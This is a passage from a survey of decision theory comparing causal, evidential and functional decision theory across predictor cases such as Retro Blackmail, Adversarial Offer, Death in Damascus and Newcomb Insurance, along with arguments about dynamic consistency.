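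Soares and Fallenstein work out what decision rule a causal agent would adopt if it could choose any rule. From then on, the agent would do whatever CDT would have ranked best at the time of the rewrite. Suppose it rewrites itself on Monday and faces Newcomb's problem on Wednesday. It would take one box if the predictor examined it on Tuesday, but both if the predictor examined it on Sunday, even if the two games look identical. Similarly, it would refuse a blackmailer who had studied the new program but pay one who had studied the old one.

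The agent's best choice is less clear if it has no idea which predictors it will meet. Schwarz describes a game called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts the million in the opaque box only for those who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this game, so people disposed to take one box in the original get $1,000, and those disposed to take both get $1,001,000. With perfect predictors, a one-box disposition gains $999,000 in Newcomb's problem and loses $1,000,000 in the Revenge, so it is worth acquiring only if Newcomb's problem is at least slightly more likely. Schwarz sees no general reason to think so. One of his readers replied that people often decide whom to trust by judging character, while demons who reward untrustworthy people are rare. That seems right about ordinary life, but it makes the disposition's value depend on who is doing the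 predicting.

### Retro Blackmail

The rewritten agent is still vulnerable to threats from anyone who has its original program. Soares and Fallenstein show this with Retro Blackmail, a variant of their virus example.

The sums are the same as before. If the researcher releases the virus, she and the agent each lose $150 million unless the agent pays her $100 million. She releases it only if she is confident of payment. This time she has the agent's original source code. After she obtains the code but before she decides whether to release the virus, the agent can install a patch that would make it refuse all such demands. The agent knows all this. The researcher also knows about the patch, so she must work out from the original code whether the agent would install it.

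An agent that would install the patch is safe, because the researcher can work this out and will keep the virus to herself. But a causal agent regards the researcher's model of it, which Soares and Fallenstein describe as a copy, as something that its own choice cannot affect. It therefore considers two possibilities:

| | The copy would install the patch | The copy would decline it |
|---|---|---|
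| The agent installs the patch | $0 | −$150 million |
| The agent declines the patch | $0 | −$100 million |

If the copy would install the patch, the researcher never releases the virus, and the agent's choice makes no difference. If the copy would decline, the researcher will release it, and the agent does better if it can still pay. Declining is never worse and may be $50 million better, so CDT recommends declining. The copy runs the same program, so it also declines, and the researcher releases the virus and collects $100 million.

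A causal agent might pay to avoid the patch. If it assigns probability *q* to the copy declining, installing the patch has an expected cost of $50 million × *q*. Soares and Fallenstein note that *q* could consistently be 1, in which case the agent would pay $49 million to prevent the installation. It would then lose $149 million in total, whereas an agent that accepted the patch would have lost nothing.

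Committing earlier would not help. The researcher inspects the code the agent started with, so no change the agent makes to itself can affect what she sees. Its programmers could have protected it by writing different code, but a causal agent has no reason to make that change itself. EDT would recommend installing the patch, because installing it would be evidence that the copy would install it too.

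The example works only if the researcher cannot see whether the agent has installed the patch. If she could check its current program before releasing the virus, installing the patch would prevent the blackmail, and a causal agent would pay up to $100 million to do it. A cautious researcher would want to check, and an agent that could prove it had changed would want to show her. Retro Blackmail is therefore a problem for self-modifying agents that cannot convince others they have changed.

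### Is the copy independent of the agent?

In the ordinary sense of causation, the copy seems independent of the agent. If a stray particle struck the agent's hardware and made it install the patch, the researcher's copy would still decline. The two behave alike because they have a common cause, the original program.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that causal independence is what matters. They imagine two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but someone who asks what would follow if the sum came out differently should imagine both displays changing. FDT treats the agent and the copy like the two calculators. The agent asks what would happen if its program produced a different answer, so it imagines the copy's answer changing too and installs the patch.

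A causal decision theorist could try to get the same result by drawing a causal graph in which one node stands for the program's output and arrows run from it to both the agent's act and the copy's. Soares and Fallenstein complain that CDT does not settle how to draw such graphs. But a program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, and no physical event could change it. Someone who counts changing it as an intervention has accepted the main idea of FDT, even if she still calls her theory CDT.

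CDT might recommend the patch for another reason if the agent cannot tell whether it is real or a simulation. Suppose the researcher forecasts the agent's choice by running a full simulation of it, and the simulated agent cares about the real one's money. Suppose also that the agent thinks it is equally likely to be either, and expects both to decline. Installing the patch would save the real agent from the virus if the agent is the simulation, but lose $150 million if it is real, for an expected loss of $75 million. If it declines, the real agent loses $100 million in either case. CDT therefore recommends the patch, as it would whenever the chance of being the simulation was above one in three.

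The thought that she might be simulated helps an agent less once a demand has arrived in mechanical blackmail. If she expects to pay, she should think it equally likely that she is real or simulated. Refusing would then mean a 50 per cent chance of losing $1,000,000 to save $1,000, so she pays. If she is sure that she will refuse, she can conclude that she is simulated, because the blackmailer never sends real demands to refusers, so she refuses. She therefore does whatever she expects to do, and CDT gives a payer no way to become a refuser. As with the termite letter, the approach also fails if the predictor does not use a simulation.

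### Must a theory recommend itself?

Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision rule for a series of problems is itself a decision problem. A rule is self-recommending if, by its own standard, it is among the best rules to adopt. Meacham makes this precise by comparing strategies, each of which specifies an act for every decision problem an agent might face. Given an agent's beliefs and desires, a rule is self-recommending if the strategies its followers carry out are among those it ranks highest.

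No sensible rule passes this test for everyone. An agent may expect to forget something, to want different things later, or to give in to temptation, as a drinker might at a bar. She then has good reason to prefer a strategy that her later self would not choose. Meacham therefore restricts the test to agents who will update their beliefs in the standard way, keep the same desires, and almost certainly follow the rule.

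EDT still fails in the game with two transparent boxes, and CDT fails in mechanical blackmail. CDT can also fail without a predictor, as Meacham shows with a case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does with the other pieces, she is better off taking the one in front of her. So CDT recommends taking all of them, and she ends up with −9. CDT would rank a strategy of stopping after 100 pieces much higher.

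Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's inability to bind herself and do not count the case against the theory. Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different decision problem, and that the theory's good advice there does not excuse its bad advice in the original one. Her inability would excuse the theory if no rule could help an agent who cannot bind herself, but some rules can, including Meacham's own Cohesive Decision Theory. He admits that his theory has odd results too, such as recommending that the drinker go to the bar. In Retro Blackmail, a causal agent can bind itself but declines to.

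Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, argues that a decision theory that fails the test cannot be correct. If a correct theory prohibited its own use, it would be irrational to use a theory that is always right about which options are rationally permissible, and he thinks that cannot be irrational. His main targets are theories that treat risk or uncertainty in unusual ways. His proof that ordinary expected utility theory passes assumes that the states of the world are independent of the agent's options. A predictor who responds to the agent's decision rule violates that assumption.

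Predictors also make his premise doubtful. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT. Anyone who met her would have reason to adopt EDT, whichever theory was correct, so the fact that people do worse by following a theory doesn't by itself show that the theory is wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this game unfair. They still expect the correct theory to endorse its own use in fair games, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in the problem at hand. Mechanical blackmail is fair in this sense, so CDT fails by their standard.

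A causal decision theorist can reply that the best disposition sometimes doesn't produce the best act, as Parfit held about the man who takes a drug to resist a robber. In mechanical blackmail, she can then say that CDT gives good advice at both times, since it recommends acquiring the disposition to refuse while doing so can still help. She cannot say this about Retro Blackmail, where CDT recommends against acquiring the disposition. There she has to maintain that the patch never protected anyone, and that the agents who install it were already safe because of their original code.

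## Can a predictor take money from a causal decision theorist?

A blackmailer has to put a causal agent in danger before she can take his money, but the predictor in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) needs no threat. She offers boxes for sale, and her customer can decline at no cost. If he follows CDT, he buys one and loses money on average.

"Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists" presents a case against CDT that is meant to be stronger than Newcomb's problem, where a causal agent never hands over money that she could have kept. Someone who can profit from causal agents also has a reason to set up the game, whereas nobody gains by running Newcomb's problem.

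### Two boxes for a dollar each

In Adversarial Offer, the buyer may buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. If she expected him to buy box 1, only box 2 holds money, and if she expected him to buy nothing, both do. They both think her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and he cannot randomize his choice in a way she could not predict.

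Whichever box he buys, there is a 75 per cent chance that she foresaw it and left that box empty. His average result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. EDT recommends buying nothing because this average is negative.

CDT treats the contents as fixed. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and *p*₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Box 1 holds money unless she expected him to buy it, so the chance that it is full is *p*₀ + *p*₂. For box 2 the chance is *p*₀ + *p*₁. Since the three probabilities add up to 1,

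$$(p_0+p_2)+(p_0+p_1)=1+p_0\ge 1.$$

At least one box is therefore at least 50 per cent likely to hold $3. A causal decision theorist values that box's contents at $1.50 or more, so by his theory he should pay $1 for it. Once he has paid, he infers from his purchase that the box is probably empty, and he values its contents at 75 cents.

The seller can profit with much less accuracy. If she is right with probability ½ + ε about a buyer who always takes one box, she profits on average by putting in any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 55 per cent accuracy, she could put in $2.10. A buyer who follows CDT would value the better box at $1.05 or more, but the boxes she sells would hold 94.5 cents on average.

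A causal decision theorist might object that nobody could predict him even that well. Oesterheld and Conitzer point to rock-paper-scissors, which has a similar structure. One online program that predicts people's moves from their earlier moves had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 per cent more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program, anyone with his source code can predict him perfectly.

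### Paying to cancel the offer

A causal decision theorist may also dismiss an average loss, because calculating it means treating the purchase as evidence about what is in the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer is due to face the two boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20.

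He could refuse to pay on Monday, buy nothing on Tuesday and keep all his money. But he knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box. On Monday that purchase is still in the future, so he forecasts its result as an onlooker would and expects to lose 25 cents. CDT therefore recommends paying the 20 cents, which is the smaller loss.

This is a diachronic Dutch book, a series of offers over time that an agent handles as her theory recommends and that leaves her poorer whatever happens. The 20 cents are gone whether or not the seller predicted correctly, because paying ends the game. The argument that he will pay rests on these assumptions:

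- He will buy a box on Tuesday if the sale goes ahead, and he knows this on Monday.
- He cannot bind himself on Monday to buy nothing on Tuesday.
- The seller has already made her prediction, and she did not try to predict whether he would pay to cancel.
- He cannot randomise in a way that she fails to foresee.
- He knows the rules, cares only about the average amount of money he ends up with, and thinks the seller is right more than about 73 per cent of the time. Below that, he would expect to lose less than 20 cents on Tuesday.

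The buyer needs to follow CDT only on Tuesday. Someone who followed EDT on Monday but knew he would switch to CDT overnight would also pay. A Dutch book is normally disqualified if the seller knows more than the buyer, but this scheme doesn't depend on the seller's extra knowledge. A third party could make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them to a seller who never looks inside.

In the earlier cases where CDT reversed its advice, the agent could at first influence the forecast and later could not. Here the buyer cannot influence the forecast on either day, and she need not learn anything on Monday night. The only change is that Tuesday's purchase goes from being a future act to a present one. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore think that this inconsistency is much harder to excuse than the one in Newcomb's problem.

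The conflict shows up on Monday too. If the buyer could choose a complete plan then, CDT would value at least one of the plans "don't pay, then buy box 1" and "don't pay, then buy box 2" at 50 cents or more. But it values leaving the choice of box to his Tuesday self at −25 cents. Arntzenius's proof that CDT avoids foreseeable regret does not rule this out, because it concerns how the value of a single option changes as the agent learns more, and CDT values buying box 1 the same on both days.

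### Acts that undermine themselves

The more confident the buyer is that he will buy a particular box, the less that box appears to be worth. Philosophers call this problem decision instability. The standard example is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper discussed in 1978.

In the version that Soares and Levinstein use, Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. Yesterday he predicted, without any chance of error, whether she would stay or flee to Aleppo. He must wait in the city he predicted, and she dies if she is there too. Fleeing costs $1, and she values her life at $1,000. If *s* is the probability she gives to staying, then

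$$U_{\mathrm{CDT}}(\text{stay})=1{,}000(1-s)\qquad U_{\mathrm{CDT}}(\text{flee})=1{,}000\,s-1$$

If she is 90 per cent sure that she will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899, so CDT favours fleeing. As she leans towards fleeing, she becomes more confident that Death is in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better. EDT recommends staying whichever way she leans, because she dies in either city and staying saves the dollar.

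Many causal decision theorists respond that the agent should not act on her first calculation. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, sets out the procedure they recommend. The agent works out the value of each act from her present probabilities, becomes somewhat more confident that she will do the better one, revises her opinion about where Death is, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. In this case she stops at *s* = 0.5005, where she is 50.05 per cent confident that she will stay and values each act at $499.50.

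Defenders of this procedure disagree about what she should do next. William Harper thought she should act like a chance device, staying or fleeing with those probabilities. Arntzenius thought CDT tells her only what to believe about her choice. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, holds that she may do anything that looks best by probabilities reflecting all her evidence, even if she is sure to regret it, so in Damascus she may stay or flee. Soares and Levinstein object that a causal agent who follows the equilibrium will flee nearly half the time, which costs her a dollar and does not save her life.

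### A coin that Death cannot predict

In *Dicing with Death* (2014), Arif Ahmed added a way to avoid certain death. In Soares and Levinstein's retelling, fleeing is now free and the woman can buy a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin, but not how it will land. She has an even chance of surviving if she buys it and uses it to choose whether to flee, and is otherwise certain to die.

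EDT and CDT both value paying for the coin at $499. EDT values going straight to either city at nothing. But wherever she thinks Death is, she must consider at least one city at least 50 per cent likely to be safe. CDT values going straight to that city at $500 or more, so it recommends keeping the dollar.

In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu defends this advice by comparing two goalkeepers. The first saves 99 per cent of penalties by watching the kicker's face and muscles. If a kicker has a gadget that randomises her aim but leaves a small scar, she should use it against him. The second is just as successful, but he chooses a side when the kicker walks on to the pitch and then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks that using the gadget against him would only give her a scar, and that Death is like the second goalkeeper.

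The comparison makes the causal reasoning clear, but someone who favours the coin can accept the second case and draw the opposite conclusion. If the goalkeeper with his eyes shut stops 99 per cent of ordinary kicks and only half the random ones, the players with scars will score far more goals.

A better reply depends on what else Death can predict. If a woman is evenly undecided between the two cities and Death can't foresee which one she will end up in, she already has an even chance of survival without paying. Lu notes that she could also toss a penny of her own. In a post with the same title as Ahmed's paper, *Dicing with death*, Schwarz finds that the coin helps only if Death can foresee how her indecision will end but cannot foresee the toss.

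Even then, he argues, CDT doesn't recommend staying undecided. An undecided woman knows she will die, but she thinks going straight to either city would give her an even chance of surviving. Yet if she settles on a city, the other one looks better, and if she settles on the coin, going straight to a city looks just as safe and a dollar cheaper, so CDT has no stable recommendation. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, similarly argues that Arntzenius and David Wallace's defence of CDT, in which deliberation ends in a mixed decision, often depends on miscalculating expected utility.

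### Can the buyer escape by randomising or thinking longer?

The man with the two boxes can give the same replies. If he tosses a coin that the seller can't predict, he finds $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average. But CDT never ranks tossing the coin above buying the box that looks better. At best it is indifferent, when the boxes look equally good, so a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically also follows CDT and loses money.

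The seller can also discourage coin tossing. Suppose she can see the buyer reach for a coin, and empties both boxes if he does. Randomising would then cause him a loss, so CDT recommends picking a box without randomising. Leaving the boxes empty whenever she *predicts* that he will randomise would be less effective, because he might then suspect that both are empty, and CDT would recommend keeping his dollar.

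Requiring a ratifiable act, one that still looks best once he is confident of doing it, is no help either. If the seller's prediction is 75 per cent reliable whatever he does, CDT gives these values:

| He is sure that he will | Buy box 1 | Buy box 2 | Buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$0.25 | At least $1.25 | $0 |
| Buy box 2 | At least $1.25 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Buy nothing | At least $1.25 | At least $1.25 | $0 |

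In every row, another option looks better to the buyer than the one he is sure he will choose. This is clearest when he is sure he will buy nothing, because the seller would probably have foreseen that and filled both boxes.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT leads the buyer into a certain loss. On his version of the theory, a rational act must have the highest expected utility at the moment of choice, when the buyer already knows what he is about to do. The buyer therefore can't rationally choose either box and should stay undecided between them. If the seller can't foresee what he will end up doing, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay 20 cents on Monday.

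If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is then intuitively better than buying a box. That would remove the problem, but the judgement does not come from CDT, which values each box at $1.25 or more when the buyer is sure that he will leave both. Schwarz also considers whether rationality gives no guidance here. A buyer who expected to buy a box anyway would then be right to pay the 20 cents, just as he would be right to guard against any foolish act he foresaw.

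In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz lists several possible views of such cases: every act is forbidden, the theory gives no verdict, it is indeterminate which acts are permitted, or a backup rule applies. He is not sure which is right. Without a backup rule, his version of CDT recommends neither making the purchase nor keeping the dollar.

### Ahmed's button and the bet

One cannot dismiss Ahmed's sequential argument against CDT (*Evidence, Decision and Causality*, 2014) by saying that no choice is stable. Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* gives the details. An agent may press a button. Pressing costs her $1 if a reliable predictor predicted that she would press, and pays her $1 if it predicted that she would not. Before she learns the result, she may bet that the prediction was right. The bet pays $0.50 if it was and costs $1.50 if it wasn't.

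| | Predictor foresaw pressing | Predictor foresaw not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| Don't press, then bet | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |
| Don't press, don't bet | $0 | $0 |

By the time she considers the bet, she knows whether she pressed. If she thinks the predictor is right more than 75 per cent of the time, betting has a positive expected value, and CDT recommends it. Suppose that, before deciding whether to press, she expects to take the bet and gives probability *q* to the predictor having predicted that she would press. Pressing will lose her exactly 50 cents whether or not the predictor was right, and not pressing has an expected value of 0.50 − 2*q* dollars. If *q* is above one half, CDT recommends pressing, although she could avoid any loss by neither pressing nor betting. EDT recommends leaving the button alone and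 taking the bet, for a probable gain of 50 cents.

Ahmed's general explanation, in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, is that CDT ignores what an agent's act indicates about things it does not cause while she is choosing, but lets the same evidence affect her next decision once she has acted. He blames the idea that agents have a special perspective on their own acts, from which connections that any onlooker can see are irrelevant or invisible. The man with the two boxes has the same problem, except that he sees his purchase as an onlooker would before he makes it.

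Schwarz replies that *q* should not stay above one half. The agent trusts the predictor, so if she concludes that she shouldn't press, she will also conclude that the predictor foresaw this. Deliberation can end in three stable states. She expects to lose 50 cents if she is sure she will press, to gain 50 cents if she is sure she won't, and to break even if she is evenly undecided and the predictor can foresee how her indecision ends. Schwarz thinks she should settle on the best of these and not press the button.

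This prevents the loss, but only by adding a rule for choosing among stable states. A more permissive theory would allow any of them, including pressing. Schwarz doubts that pressing is stable even on that theory. To test it, the agent has to ask what would happen if she didn't press. If she would then think the predictor had made a mistake, she would decline the bet and break even, which is better than losing 50 cents. That depends on whether she should imagine still trusting the predictor after an act she is sure she won't do, and Schwarz says the answer isn't obvious.

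### Paying to switch boxes

Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* presents a case that causes trouble even for theories that accept only stable choices. There are three boxes, A, B and C, and the one the predictor expected the agent to end up with is always empty. If the predictor predicted A, there is $100 in B and a bill for $100 in C. If it predicted B, the money is in C and the bill is in A. If it predicted C, the money is in A and the bill is in B. The predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, and each of the two possible mistakes has a probability of 10 per cent.

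Suppose that the agent tells an assistant to fetch A. The assistant takes C off the menu and offers to fetch B instead for $60. B pays $100 more than A if the predictor foresaw either A or B, and $200 less if the predictor foresaw C. She can no longer end up with C, so the probability of that last forecast is 0.1 whichever box she takes. The advantage of B over A is therefore

$$0.9\times 100-0.1\times 200=70.$$

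This is $10 more than the fee, so CDT recommends switching, no matter how confident she is about what she will do. If she had asked for B, the same calculation would favour paying to switch to C, and from C she would pay to switch to A.

Whichever box she ends up with contains $0 on average, so she loses $60 on average. If the predictor is infallible, she loses exactly $60. Even if the predictor is fallible, she is certain to be $60 poorer than if she had asked for her final box at the start and refused to switch. Gallow shows that she would also pay $60 just to have the assistant offer her B before A and C, instead of A before B and C.

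Randomising or deliberating longer does not help, because switching still looks better when she is certain that she will switch. The argument relies only on what Gallow calls Minimal CDT, the principle that if one of two acts would have the higher causal expected utility whichever she chose, she should choose that act. Causal decision theory needs this principle to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

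Gallow accepts both the principle and the loss. He compares the agent to a community whose members each act rationally but together ruin a shared pasture. The agent's earlier and later selves are like separate people who can't coordinate, so a series of rational choices can leave her worse off.

Schwarz rejects the comparison. People ruin a common pasture because each cares about their own share, and he argues that this can't happen among people who care only about the total. The agent's earlier and later selves both want to maximize the same total. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor treats followers of the two theories differently. A causal agent's first box probably contains a bill for $100, since the predictor foresaw that she would pay to leave it, while an evidential agent's first box is probably empty.

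Anyone who accepts this kind of answer in Newcomb's problem can accept it here. But there is more to explain in this case, because the causal agent pays $60 for a box she could have had for free.

### Which versions of causal decision theory lose?

Oesterheld and Conitzer aim their argument at "orthodox" CDT, which they take to use the probabilities the buyer has before he considers what he will do. Schwarz objects that he knows of nobody who has defended such a theory. In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow describes the orthodox view differently, as the view that an act is permissible at a given time if it has the highest expected utility at that time, whether or not deliberation is over. Gallow names Brad Armendt as a defender of this view, which *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) calls "unadorned" causal decision theory.

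Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that CDT is now a family of theories. They all recommend an act that does better whatever the predictor foresaw. They come apart when each of two acts looks better on the assumption that the predictor foresaw it, and he sorts them into four groups:

- Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson give the same answer as EDT, comparing the acts on the assumption that the predictor foresaw each one correctly.
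- Ralph Wedgwood, Gallow, Abelard Podgorski and David Barnett in effect add up each act's payoffs under both predictions and choose the act with the higher total.
- Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco allow either act.
- Joyce makes the answer depend on how likely the agent thought each act was when she began to deliberate.

Ahmed's button is a case of this kind if the agent will take the bet whether or not she presses it. Under the Arntzenius and Gustafsson rule, she compares −$0.50 for pressing with $0.50 for not pressing, so she does not press. Spencer and Fusco's view allows her to press, and Joyce's view leads her to press if she starts out fairly sure that she will.

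Under the rule that adds up payoffs, both acts total −$1, so she may press. If pressing costs $0.95 instead of $1 when the predictor foresaw it, pressing totals −$0.95 and the rule requires it. She is then certain to lose either 45 or 50 cents.

Gallow's own version of that rule rates an act by how much better it would look than the alternative, supposing that she had chosen it. The rule handles Death's coin well, because it favours buying the coin. If she buys it, she will think that she would have done $1 better by going straight to a city. If she goes straight to a city, she will think that she would have done $499 better with the coin. But under the same rule, the man should buy one of the two boxes. If he buys, he will think that he would have done 25 cents better by declining, and if he declines, he will think that he would have done at least $1.25 better by buying. He would then pay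 20 cents on Monday to cancel the sale.

The next table assumes that Death and the seller can foresee how indecision will end, but not the toss of Death's coin.

| Version of CDT | Death's coin | Two boxes for sale | Ahmed's button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armendt's unadorned theory | Refuse | Buy one | Press if *q* is above one half |
| Joyce's deliberation | Refuse | Buy one | Press if she starts out leaning that way |
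| Schwarz's best stable choice | No stable choice | No stable choice | Don't press |
| Gallow's comparison | Buy | Buy one | Either |

### Would caution protect the buyer?

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a change to CDT that would save the man's dollar. He could consider a range of probabilities that each box is full, rather than a single one. Under some of them, box 1 is probably empty, and under others box 2 is. If he judges each act by the probabilities that make it look worst, he will buy neither box, and so he has no reason to pay on Monday. He will still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more whatever the probabilities are.

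The same caution makes the agent lose money with Ahmed's button. If she expects to take the bet afterwards, pressing costs her 50 cents for certain. But under some of the probabilities she considers, the predictor probably foresaw that she would press, and not pressing then has an expected loss of more than 50 cents. Because she judges each option by its worst case, she presses and loses the 50 cents.

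Solomon defends a different sort of caution, in reply to the Frustrater, a case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor put $100 in B if she predicted that the agent would take A, $100 in A if she predicted B, and $50 in each box if she predicted the envelope. Under standard CDT, one of the boxes always has an expected value of at least $50, so the theory never recommends the envelope, even though an agent who takes a box will probably find it empty.

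Solomon uses a theory by Lara Buchak in which an agent may give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst result. For instance, if she squares that chance, and thinks the predictor is 50 per cent likely to have foreseen the envelope and 25 per cent likely to have foreseen each box, then each box is worth $31.25 to her and the envelope $40. She can therefore take the envelope without treating her choice as evidence. Solomon adds that a causal decision theorist who thinks such caution irrational can dismiss the intuition that favours the envelope. He concedes that caution does not solve every problem of this kind.

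If the buyer squares the chance of finding money in each of the two boxes for sale, a box that is 50 per cent likely to be full is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 to him, so he declines. But he still buys if he thinks one of the boxes is more than about 58 per cent likely to be full. A better predictor could also tempt him by raising the prize. If she were right 90 per cent of the time and put $5 in each box that she expected him to leave, he would value a box with a 50 per cent chance of being full at 25 cents more than its price. The boxes he bought would hold only 50 cents on average, so he would lose an average of 50 cents on each.

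## Can any theory stay consistent against a predictor, and must it?

An agent who presses Ahmed's button and then takes the bet has followed CDT at each step, yet CDT would have rejected the two acts as a package. Schwarz names the two sides of this mismatch in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. A plan is choosable if it would be rational to settle on at the start, and implementable if it would be rational to carry out step by step. One might expect two principles to link them:

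- Every choosable plan is implementable, so an agent who judges a plan best may carry it out.
- Every implementable plan is choosable, so choices that are rational one by one add up to a plan that is rational as a whole.

Nobody expects these principles to hold for an agent whose desires change or who updates her beliefs badly. Schwarz's cases are troubling because they involve neither.

### Two choices with no news in between

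Newcomb Insurance, which Schwarz takes from Ahmed, starts with a small Newcomb problem. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the opaque box. Before anyone opens it, she must bet on whether the prediction was correct. If she bets that it was correct, she wins $25 if she is right and loses $75 if she is wrong. If she bets that it was incorrect, she wins $75 or loses $25. She is almost certain that the prediction was correct.

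| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If she could choose a whole plan, CDT would reject both plans that include a bet on "right", because each pays $50 less in every column than the plan with the other box choice (one or both) and a bet on "wrong".

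But once she has taken her boxes, she thinks the predictor probably foresaw her choice, so CDT recommends betting "right". If she expects to make that bet, taking one box and taking both are each stable choices. Schwarz thinks she should settle on the better one, taking one box, and she will then probably finish with $125. She has then carried out a plan that was not choosable, so the second principle fails, even though she has learned only what she herself did.

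The first principle holds here only because no plan is choosable, since whichever one she leans towards, another looks better. Suppose she can also toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take, and the predictor can foresee that she will toss it but not how it will land. She can then rationally plan to toss the coin and bet "wrong", which is worth $75 on average. But according to Schwarz's version of CDT, when she faces the choices separately she should still take one box and bet "right", so the first principle fails as well.

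The agent does $50 better by making the choices separately. Schwarz points out that if she controlled both at once, she could not rationally intend to take one box, and the predictor would be less likely to fill that box. She should therefore turn down a chance to bind her later choice. This explanation does not apply to blackmail, where an agent would do better if she could bind herself to refuse.

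Whether a causal agent can stick to her plan depends largely on which version of CDT she follows. A permissive version allows any stable choice, while Schwarz's version allows only the best stable one. He proves that a permissive causal agent may always continue a plan she could rationally have chosen, provided she receives no news between choices. His own version does not guarantee this, as he shows with an example in which an infallible predictor foresees which of two buttons the agent will press. If the predictor foresaw that she would press only the first, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. If the predictor foresaw anything else, she gets $10 for pressing both and otherwise nothing. Pressing both is the only stable plan, because someone who meant to press only the first would do better by pressing neither. But once she has pressed the first button, she can no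 longer press neither. Leaving the second alone is now stable and pays $12 instead of $10, so under Schwarz's version she must stop halfway through her plan.

The permissive version has trouble in stranger cases. In one from Schwarz's *A plan you shouldn't follow*, the agent can go through a left-hand door to a box containing $7, or through a right-hand door to a black box and a white box. A psychologist has predicted which of these two boxes the agent would take and has put $10 in it. Suppose the agent is sure that she will go left and has no idea which box she would take on the right. Going right and taking the black box then has an expected value of $5 for her, as does going right and taking the white box, so going left is the best plan. But if she went right, she would find $10 in whichever box she took. Going right is therefore the better act, even though both plans that include it are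 worse than the plan to go left.

In a comment to Schwarz, Gallow raised his own three-box case as a further difficulty. At the start, every acceptable plan involves keeping the first box, but once the agent has a box, CDT requires her to pay $60 to switch. Schwarz agreed that this appears to violate the principle about continuing a plan, at least if the predictor can foresee how the agent's indecision will end.

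### Beyond causal decision theory

These conflicts arise when an agent's acts are also evidence about a forecast. Causal reasoning about a series of choices does not produce them by itself. *Subjective Causality (2024)* argues that an agent who represents her acts as interventions in a causal model will be dynamically consistent about sequences of simple interventions.

In *Evidence, Causality, and Sequential Choice*, Rothfus (2018) compared Ahmed's argument against CDT with an example due to Skyrms and concluded that EDT fares little better. His 2024 paper of the same name shows more generally that, under the assumptions about belief that make CDT and EDT inconsistent, every decision theory that satisfies a certain pair of attractive postulates is inconsistent too. Switching to a third theory therefore helps only if that theory violates one of the postulates.

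The following argument, which is not Rothfus's, uses two modest principles and applies to many theories at once. The first is that, while an agent can still influence a forecast, she should rank policies by how well she would do on average under each. The second is that, once she knows exactly what would result from each act, she should choose the act with the better result.

Suppose that in mechanical blackmail the blackmailer targets every payer and, by mistake, one refuser in a million. Before the forecast, a policy of refusing costs $1 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so the first principle favours refusing. Once the demand arrives, refusing costs $1,000,000 and paying costs $1,000, so the second principle favours paying. This argument doesn't depend on how a theory treats evidence or causation, so it applies to EDT, CDT and any other theory that accepts both principles,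 provided that the agent trusts the blackmailer's accuracy beforehand and believes the demand when it comes. FDT avoids the conflict because it rejects the second principle.

### Ways to restore consistency

One response is to change what the agent believes about her own acts. In his doctoral thesis, *The Logic of Planning*, Rothfus defends a principle called Autonomy, under which a rational agent treats an act as evidence only of what she thinks it causes. He shows how to turn a causal agent's violations of Autonomy into dynamic inconsistencies, and proves that a causal agent who respects Autonomy is dynamically consistent.

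Newcomb Insurance shows how this works. Suppose the agent gives a 60 per cent probability to the predictor having foreseen one box, however many she takes. The best plan is to take both and bet "wrong", which is worth

$$0.6\times 175-0.4\times 25=95.$$

After taking both boxes, she still thinks it 60 per cent likely that the predictor expected her to take only one, and so that the forecast was probably wrong. The bet in the best plan is also the best bet when she comes to make it.

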